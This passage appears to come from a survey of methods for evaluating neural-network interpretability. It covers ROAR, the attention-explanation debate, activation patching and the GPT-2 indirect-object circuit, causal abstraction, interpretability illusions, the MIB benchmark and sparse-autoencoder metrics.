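Their remedy was ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". For each saliency method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by importance and replaced the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with an average colour. They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images and measured its accuracy on altered test images. A better method should cause a larger fall in accuracy.

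They first checked this on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. A ranking that put those four last was as wrong as possible, but without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, so the ranking appeared to work. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the features were gone.

On each of three datasets of real photographs, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. The gradient had passed the sanity checks, so a method can depend on the model's weights and still be bad at finding the pixels that matter. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine the maps of 15 noisy copies of an image, did far better than chance.

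ROAR requires a lot of computation. The ROAR study produced 540 altered datasets and trained five networks for each. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of removal, with three repeats, which required 120 training runs. This was too much computation to do on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million photographs, so the paper used a set of much smaller images.

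A more serious drawback is that ROAR tests a new network instead of the one the map explains. Suppose a saliency map correctly marks the snow for the classifier in the wolf and husky experiment. After researchers remove the snow and retrain, the new network may learn to use the animals' ears. Accuracy would then stay high, so the correct map would get a bad score.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that inputs can contain redundant information. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels very probably mattered to the original network, and that testing several levels of removal should expose redundancy. This defends high scores well, but low scores less so. *GANMEX* (2020) concludes that ROAR is more an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

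Retraining also introduces distortions. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) observes that the new network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. For example, it could recognise a wolf from the shape of the removed area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists eleven studies that used ROAR to compare methods and reports that ROAR scores favour blurry maps. This might partly explain the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which tended to remove whole objects instead of scattered pixels.

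### The dispute over attention

Many language models contain an attention mechanism, which gives each word a weight and bases the prediction on the weighted mixture of the words' internal representations. The weights are available for every prediction without extra computation and look like an explanation, and researchers often presented them as one. Jain and Wallace (2019) objected to this in *Attention is not Explanation*.

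Jain and Wallace's first of two tests was whether attention weights agree with other measures of importance, such as the change in the output when a word is left out. The agreement was modest. On one set of film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure averaged about 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspect that the larger model blends information from the whole sentence into each word's representation, so a high weight on "waste" may reflect more than that word alone.

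In the second test, they kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for very different attention weights that would give the same prediction. One review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the model put much of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" and left the prediction unchanged. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same prediction, presenting one of them as the reason for it is misleading.

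Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the first test convincing but rejected the second. In a trained model, one component computes the attention weights, and it has learned to do so together with all the other parts. Jain and Wallace had overwritten its output by hand, separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce such weights. And the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own:

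- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the model did almost as well as before (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect), so attention was hardly needed there and these datasets couldn't settle anything.
- They retrained the model from different random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. In one medical dataset it varied a lot for patients without the condition, which made the alternative weights found there less remarkable.
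- They gave the weights to a simpler model that reads each word in isolation. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original model's attention and 0.863 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different attention. This worked on all four remaining datasets, although the weights usually differed less than those found by hand. When they gave the second model's weights to the simple word-by-word model, its score on film reviews fell to 0.700.

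These results support both sides, since trained attention contains information about which words matter, but a model can reach the same predictions with quite different attention. The two teams mainly disagreed about the right test. Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to be close to unique, while Wiegreffe and Pinter also counted it as evidence if the weights were useful to another model. Jain and Wallace admitted that several explanations might be valid at once, and Wiegreffe and Pinter warned researchers against treating attention as the "one true, faithful" account.

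ERASER's results are consistent with this. On film reviews, attention matched the passages people had marked better than LIME did, but its comprehensiveness was lower (0.13 against 0.19). The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) described the debate as unlikely to be resolved soon.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers kept inventing their own tests of faithfulness, each with its own implicit definition. They traced these tests to three assumptions:

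- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied on this when they trained a second model to imitate the first.
- **The prediction assumption:** a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights here.
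- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency belong here.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe these assumptions without defending them, and it is easy to find cases where they fail. For example, the two words in "not good" don't contribute independently. The model assumption is especially awkward for mechanistic interpretability. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result. A correct account of how they work would describe them differently, but it would be unfaithful under the model assumption. The assumption makes more sense for saliency maps, if they only need to describe how outputs depend on inputs.

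Researchers had mostly used such tests to prove methods unfaithful by finding a counterexample. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because every interpretation goes wrong on some inputs. They want a graded standard for how faithful a method is on a given model and task, or on a group of similar inputs. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions. They left developing the measure as a challenge to the field. ERASER's scores are graded, but a judge couldn't tell from a comprehensiveness score of 0.19 whether an explanation was faithful enough to rely on.

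### Measures that disagree

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether scores for saliency maps are consistent, with methods psychologists use to check questionnaires. Using one image classifier, they scored maps from four saliency methods and an edge detector on two common measures. One measure removes pixels cumulatively in order of importance, and the other removes them one at a time. The scores depended on details such as whether a removed pixel was replaced with an average colour or a random one, a choice that earlier studies had largely left unexplained. The ranking of methods on one image could be a poor guide to their ranking on another, and the two measures didn't seem to capture the same quality.

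Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that better measurement won't remove this conflict. They prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third measure, infidelity, can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. (Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs.)

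A made-up example shows how this can happen. A classifier gives the review "not good, and dull" a 0.9 probability of being negative. One explanation highlights "not" and another highlights "dull":

| Highlighted word | p without it | p with it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| "dull" | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

"Not" scores best on comprehensiveness because the review becomes half positive without it, while "dull" scores best on sufficiency because it is negative by itself. Neither result is wrong, because a highlighted word can mean "the prediction depended on this" or "this was enough for the prediction", and the highlighting doesn't show which. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is an incomplete requirement until somebody specifies what the explanation means, and that this meaning should depend on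 how the explanation will be used. They apply this to the notices in which US lenders must give the principal reasons for refusing credit. The rules and purposes of these notices justify some of the choices in a procedure proposed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, but don't settle others.

Some measures also favour certain methods by design. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a check that the importance scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and for a reference input. Methods built to have this property pass trivially. One of them, Integrated Gradients, did no better than chance in ROAR.

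Researchers still use the older measures despite these problems. *CID* (2025) calls comprehensiveness and sufficiency a "robust framework", and *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses them to test whether explanations stay faithful after parts of a language model are removed. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) tries to correct the problem of unfamiliar inputs, now called missingness bias, but still includes both scores among its measures. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) more carefully reports them alongside separate measures of usefulness, because the two kinds of measure address different questions. The two scores have probably survived partly because they take little compute, as DeYoung and colleagues mentioned in 2019, and partly because using them makes new results easy to compare with old ones.

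### Claims that could turn out false

Leavitt and Morcos, who wrote *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, thought the field's main weakness lay in the claims themselves, because researchers often didn't say what result would count against them. For example, a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears suggests that ears matter to the classifier. A testable version of that claim might be that covering the ears lowers the classifier's confidence in "cat" more than covering an equally large area elsewhere. Leavitt and Morcos also complained that researchers rarely checked their methods before relying on them, judged by looking at selected examples instead of measuring, and seldom ran controlled experiments with people. They still considered intuition a good source of hypotheses, as long as somebody then tests them.

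*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the same standard to newer work that intervenes on a model's internal parts. It finds the hypotheses in this work better, ranging from weakly to moderately falsifiable. To use an explanation to guide repairs, however, researchers would need to identify an internal part that stays the same from case to case, predict the effect of changing it, and say in advance what would count as failure.

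## Tests that intervene on the model's internal parts

To learn which internal parts of a model cause a behaviour, researchers have to change those parts and measure what happens. Deleting words from an input can show that the model depends on them, but not what it does with them, and a probe may find information that the model never uses. According to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), some researchers distinguish mechanistic interpretability from other interpretability work by its use of this kind of causal analysis.

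Most of the research in this section studies transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes them in a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

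### Activation patching

The basic method is activation patching. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain it with two sentences about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save the activation of one component, such as an attention head.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's activation with the saved one.
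3. Compare the output with the model's normal output for the second sentence.

If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where landmarks are. The effect is usually smaller, so researchers measure the change in the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The difference between two answers' logits determines the odds between them, so a difference of 3.5 makes one answer about 33 times as probable as the other.

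Patching has an advantage over deleting a component because the copied activation is one the component produces on some input. But the rest of the network is still processing the other sentence, so the combination of activations may not occur in normal operation. The choice of sentences also limits what patching can find. Both landmark sentences call for the name of a city, so swapping activations between them won't reveal the parts that make the model predict a city.

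### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the logit difference between them averaged 3.56.

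The task suits this kind of research because a simple algorithm can solve it by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task, partly because the answer is a single token, which makes success "easy to score".

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They used path patching, which changes a head's activation only along chosen routes through the network, so that they could separate its direct effect on a later part from its indirect effects. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names. They arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes, three of which carry out the main steps:

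- Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already occurred and pass on the position of the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) use this signal to turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
- Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They tested some of these descriptions separately. For the name movers, they simulated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

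Disabling all three name movers at once reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over the job. A test that removes a part and looks for damage can therefore miss important parts when others compensate for them. The model also has two heads that push against the correct name.

### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(M) is the model's average logit difference. F(C) is the same quantity after they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. C∖K is the circuit without a set of heads K.

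Faithfulness requires the circuit to do the task about as well as the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything the model uses for the task. Suppose a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out half of the explanation. The omission shows up when researchers disable that mechanism in both the circuit and the model, because the circuit fails and the model doesn't. So for every set K of heads in the circuit:

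|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

Minimality requires every part to be necessary. For each part v of the circuit, there should be some set K of other parts such that removing v as well makes a large difference:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| should be large.

The set K is there because of redundancy. A backup head may seem useless until the heads it backs up are gone.

The circuit did worst on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. The gaps were small when they chose K at random or removed a whole class of heads. But when they built K one step at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't say what they had in common.

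Wang and colleagues also compared their circuit with a naive one that left out the backup heads and the heads that push against the answer. The naive circuit's faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. Random removals easily showed that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the hardest search. Every part of the full circuit passed the minimality test, if the threshold is changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. That is a low bar, and they acknowledge that some heads contribute little.

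The circuit also does not include the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. When they disabled every MLP after the first layer, the model could not do the task.

### Testing what the parts compute

The three criteria test whether a circuit contains the right heads, but not whether the heads are labeled correctly. A circuit could pass even if "name mover" were a bad description of what its heads do. Two other approaches test these descriptions.

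Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) treats an explanation as a claim about which activations researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose the explanation is that the S-inhibition heads pass on only whether the repeated name came first or second. Then swapping the heads' activations between any two sentences where the repeated name has the same position should leave the behaviour unchanged, even if the names differ. Researchers test the explanation by making these swaps and checking whether the behaviour changes. This explanation would probably fail the test, because Wang and colleagues found that the heads also pass on which name was repeated.

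A common score is the percentage of loss recovered, where loss is the model's prediction error and 100% means that the swaps did no harm. The score depends on how many swaps the hypothesis allows. A hypothesis that every activation matters allows none, so it passes automatically. Causal scrubbing also treats every path through the network separately. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the method impractical.

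In the other approach, causal abstraction, researchers start with an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. They match each variable in the algorithm to a location in the network. They then perform interchange interventions, in which they replace a variable's value with its value on a second input and replace the activations at the matching location in the same way. Mueller and colleagues give an example with addition. On "17+25", the algorithm carries a one and gets 42. On "30+47", it carries a zero. If the researchers copy that zero into the first sum, the algorithm gets 32. If the network implements the algorithm, it should also answer 32 when they copy the matching activations. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions in which the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

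*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used a stricter test on a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A set of examples passed only if the swaps between every pair succeeded in both directions. For almost every intermediate step of the proposed algorithm, some location in BERT passed on a significant number of the examples. This supports the algorithm only as an account of how BERT handles those examples. Geiger (2025) described patching, causal scrubbing, circuit analysis and several other methods in the common language of causal abstraction, and formally defined graded faithfulness, the kind of standard Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

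Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges that researchers have to guess which algorithm and locations to test, and that they may miss real structure if they guess wrong. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) addresses this problem by using interchange interventions during training to teach a network a chosen algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead keeps the algorithm fixed and uses optimisation to find the directions in activation space that best match a variable.

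### Scores that depend on the method of removal

A circuit's faithfulness score, such as 87%, depends both on the circuit and on how researchers disable the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues list six choices involved in disabling it, including whether to cut whole components or single connections, what to put in their place, and whether to intervene at every token position. Each of the seven well-known studies they compared used a different combination of these choices.

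Wang and colleagues had described the indirect-object circuit as a set of connections but tested it by replacing whole heads. Miller and colleagues retested it by cutting connections, substituting average activations at the token positions that the circuit specifies. The median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they used activations from another sentence instead of averages, or when they intervened at every position.

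A circuit's score even depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, so the circuit scores 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and as in this example, that gave their circuit the lower score. The averages also hid large differences between sentences, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

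Different ways of removing an attention head's output can test different things. Setting the output to zero removes everything the head contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Replacing it with its average over similar sentences keeps that signal and removes only the information about which name. A circuit that passes the test with averages explains how the model chooses between names, but not why it outputs a name at all.

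Miller and colleagues showed that different interventions can give conflicting results about which parts of a model are necessary, even when its mechanism is known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so the algorithm is known exactly. One such model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input preserves this information, so the connection seems unnecessary, but setting the activations to zero destroys it and makes the connection seem essential.

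An earlier study had taken the second answer as the correct circuit and tested three automatic methods that look for circuits by swapping activations. None fully recovered it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on connections and scored all three against the circuit that swapping implies, which all three recovered perfectly. The earlier failures were therefore partly due to a mismatch between two definitions of the correct circuit.

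### Effects the network doesn't normally produce

Patching a whole component is imprecise because its activation can hold many kinds of information. Methods such as DAS therefore patch only one direction in the activation. Makelov and colleagues found that patching a single direction can produce the expected change in output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged. For an input x, the hidden units are (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output comes entirely from the third unit. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

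Now suppose we patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch gives exactly the output we would expect if this direction stored the input, but only because variation in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, pushed the dormant second unit to a value it never takes in normal operation.

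They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a direction that encodes which of the two names came first. They searched once in the MLP of layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little, and once in the residual stream after that layer. This table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100%, the model no longer prefers either name on average.

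| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The part of that direction with no path to the output | 0% |
| The rest of that direction | 13.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, but patching one direction inside it removed almost half of the preference. Patching either part of that direction alone had little effect, as in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues accepted the direction in the residual stream as genuine after further experiments on how the model uses it. They recommend gathering such additional evidence whenever a patch along a direction succeeds.

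In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, argue that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the technical definition, and that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The toy network supports the first objection to some extent, because Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating its hidden layer would turn the "illusory" direction into the one that carries the signal. They think real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

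Wu and colleagues also defend DAS by arguing that its explanations still let researchers predict and control the model. That is a good defence if the aim is control, but it doesn't show that the network uses the direction when nobody intervenes. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* connects the problem to attempts to edit facts in language models. Other researchers had found that these edits can succeed in layers that don't seem to store the fact, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the model stores it. A dormant pathway would explain why such edits work.

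*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) continues the dispute. It uses the effect of patching the whole site to measure what the network does by itself. By that measure, even the direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted has too large an effect (140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole site).

### Many explanations for one network

Interventions were supposed to distinguish explanations that fit the same outputs. Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute XOR in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A".

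They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that computed XOR correctly by themselves, and found 85. Each circuit allowed an average of about 536 different readings of what its neurons compute, for a total of 45,543. They then started with two candidate algorithms and tried to match them to locations in the network. Both algorithms could be matched with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 different ways.

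As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but no network in the size experiment had exactly one reading. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't leave only one either.

These are toy networks, and a language model that performs thousands of tasks may allow fewer alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should show why. They add that several explanations can be acceptable if the goal is only to predict or control the model. But a researcher who wants to say that a model reached an answer by one line of reasoning and not another needs more than a favoured explanation that passes the test, because its rival may pass too.

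### A common benchmark

By 2025, researchers had many methods for finding circuits but no agreed way to compare them. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has two tracks and standardizes the tasks, the pairs of inputs for patching and the scores. Its four main tasks are the indirect-object task, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

The first track tests methods for locating circuits. Mueller and colleagues compute the share of the model's performance that a circuit recovers:

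f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. They noticed that researchers used faithfulness for two different aims, finding the parts that help with a task and finding all the parts that affect it. The heads that push against the right name count only for the second. MIB therefore has two scores, both computed over circuits C_k that contain a growing share k of the network's connections:

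CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

A high CPR means a method finds helpful parts, and a CMD near zero means its circuits behave like the full model. Testing circuits of many sizes also stops researchers from choosing the size at which their method scores best.

Random circuits had a CMD of about 0.7. The best method overall uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, instead of patching them one by one. It scored 0.04 or less on the indirect-object task and 0.22 on the hardest science questions. These results show progress in finding small circuits that reproduce a model's behaviour.

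In one test, Mueller and colleagues followed the approach of InterpBench, a set of models trained to contain hand-designed circuits, and trained a model with a known circuit for the indirect-object task. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method scored 0.81. Exact patching of each connection scored only 0.28, although it had the best CMD of any method on the same task in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran exact patching on too few examples, because it is slow, and that the effect of removing one connection is a poor guide to the effect of removing many. Known circuits are a valuable check, but the tasks in InterpBench are simple, and a hand-designed circuit may not resemble one that a model learns in ordinary training.

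The second track tests methods for locating a variable, such as the position of the right answer in a list of choices. DAS was generally the best. On the easier science questions, it averaged 76% accuracy for this variable in Gemma-2, compared with 63% for selected neurons and 54% for features from a sparse autoencoder. No method did well at finding the carried 1 in addition problems. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the models have no such variable or represent it in a form that the methods miss.

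DAS has an advantage here because it learns its directions by maximising the same accuracy that MIB measures. It also produced the disputed direction in GPT-2 small's MLP, and interchange accuracy alone can't rule out a dormant pathway. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a later competition based on MIB, found that non-linear methods substantially improved results on this track. More flexible methods may find variables that simpler ones miss, but they can also more easily create the effect they are meant to detect, much as a powerful probe can learn a task by itself.

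### Other inputs and practical use

Even a circuit that passes all these tests has done so only on a particular set of inputs. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made variants of four standard tasks, for example by adding a third person to the indirect-object sentences. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others. Both circuits worked on both variants in only 43 of 136 pairs of variants. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other variant, and in 7 neither did.

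The differences could be large. In one task, the model receives a list of objects in boxes and must identify what a particular box contains. For Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth.

A high score also doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with the box task and searched for one circuit. The circuit they found recovered 92% of the model's performance on arithmetic and 70% on boxes, at least as much as circuits found for each task separately. Yet the separate circuits were almost useless on each other's task, and nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections were also in one or both of them. The score alone would not have shown researchers that they were studying two tasks. Rai and colleagues propose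 grouping examples by which connections matter for them before looking for circuits.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes obstacles to using causal explanations to repair models. Changing a supposed feature often affects several behaviours, and the same change may have different effects on similar inputs.

None of the criteria for circuits requires a practical benefit, but Wang and colleagues did use their circuit to design inputs that would mislead the model. The circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name too. In one example, "Mary had a good day" came between the trip to the store and John's gift of milk. With these additions, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.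 They admitted that somebody could have found such simple examples without the circuit, and that they didn't fully understand why the examples worked. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis hadn't covered.

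## Scores used to compare sparse autoencoders

Most of the circuits in the previous section consist of attention heads, but a single head or neuron may do several unrelated things. From about 2023, many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), hoping to find parts that each stood for one concept. Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers needed another way to tell good SAEs from bad ones. They chose scores that a computer can calculate without human help and spent well over a year improving them. In 2025, several teams found that SAEs often did worse than much simpler methods on practical tasks.

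### What a sparse autoencoder optimises

An SAE converts an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, h, in which nearly every entry is zero. Each entry of h is the strength of one feature. The SAE then tries to rebuild x from h. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write the basic design as:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

training loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The SAE learns the W and b terms, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_D is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activation x̂ is essentially a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. The first part of the training loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The second part adds up the feature strengths, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how much this part counts toward the loss.

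Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active at a time. For example, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a dictionary of 73,728 features for activations of 2,304 numbers, with 80 to 320 features active at a time.

Low reconstruction error and sparsity are each easy to achieve alone. An SAE that can use all its features at once can copy the activation, and one that uses none is perfectly sparse. Researchers therefore compare reconstruction error at the same L0, and a new design counts as progress if its error is lower. But an SAE could score perfectly on both measures and still explain nothing. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature, because it could hold a separate entry for each activation.

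Rewarding sparsity can also distort the features, a problem called absorption. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with separate features for "pig" and "mammal" needs two active features whenever the text mentions a pig. If training makes the "mammal" feature stay off for pigs, the SAE needs only one active feature and its sparsity score improves. Anyone who relies on the label "mammal" will then miss the pigs. The exceptions can seem arbitrary. For example, a feature for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss the rest.

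### What "97% recovered" means

Reconstruction error treats all mistakes of the same size alike, although some may matter much more to the model than others. To measure the effect on the model, researchers insert the rebuilt activation in place of the original, let the model continue, and record its loss at predicting the next token. They compare this loss, H*, with the model's normal loss, H_orig, and its loss when they set the activation to zero, H₀:

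loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

Suppose the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the activation set to zero is 12.0, and the loss with the SAE inserted is 2.3. Then:

loss recovered = (2.3 − 12.0) / (2.0 − 12.0) = 0.97

A score of 97% is high mainly because the baseline is easy to beat. Zeroing the whole residual stream halfway through a model ruins its predictions, so almost any other replacement does better. On the same scale, a much weaker model with a loss of 3.0 would "recover" 90%.

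The gap of 0.3 looks larger when converted into training compute, because each further reduction in a language model's loss takes more compute than the last. Suppose that lowering the loss from 2.3 to 2.0 takes ten times as much compute. The model with the SAE inserted is then only as good as one trained with a tenth of the original model's compute, even though the SAE "recovered" 97% of the loss.

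Estimates for real SAEs have been about this bad or worse. When OpenAI inserted a 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the compute. Researchers who tried to convert other published scores guessed that most SAEs would fall between a hundredth and a tenth of the compute. These figures are rough because the conversion depends on a curve of loss against compute that is hard to fit precisely. They also describe an SAE at a single layer, and studying a circuit of SAE features may require SAEs at several layers.

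An SAE that loses this much could still be useful, but loss recovered doesn't measure whether the missing part matters for a given purpose.

### Language models as judges

Reconstruction scores also don't show whether people can understand the features. Elhage and colleagues rated 660 neurons by hand, but nobody can do that for every new SAE with tens of thousands of features. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, describe the method:

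1. A language model reads passages of text, along with a neuron's activations on them, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A language model uses only the description to predict the neuron's activations on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Huang and colleagues' test of GPT-4's neuron descriptions, covered in the first section, showed how far such scores can overstate a description's accuracy. The method is also expensive, so researchers who applied it to SAEs mostly used cheaper versions. For instance, Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model 100 passages for each feature and asked it to identify the half that activated the feature. The score was the share of correct answers.

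A high average over all the features can still be misleading. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, illustrated this in March 2025 with an extreme case. Suppose that activations consist of 2,000 numbers and an SAE has 100,000 features. 98,000 of the features each fire on one particular pair of words, and the other 2,000 reconstruct the activations but mean nothing to a person. The average score would be excellent, even though most of the features active on any given text would be uninterpretable.

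They recommended weighting each feature's interpretability score by how often the feature fires. They also changed the training of one SAE design to discourage features that fire on more than about a tenth of all tokens. The change made reconstruction slightly worse at the same L0, while the weighted interpretability score stayed about the same or improved.

### Random networks and known features

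The randomisation tests that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps have a counterpart for SAEs. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In some copies every weight was random, so no SAE could find learned concepts in them. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for each token, so that a repeated word was represented by a different vector each time.

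In the largest model, the automated scores for random copies overlapped with those for the trained model, while the control scored close to chance. Several reconstruction measures were also similar. Random copies of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, and earlier work at Anthropic had found a clear difference in one-layer models, so the score can sometimes distinguish trained models from random ones. It didn't do so in the larger models, which are closer to the ones researchers most want to explain.

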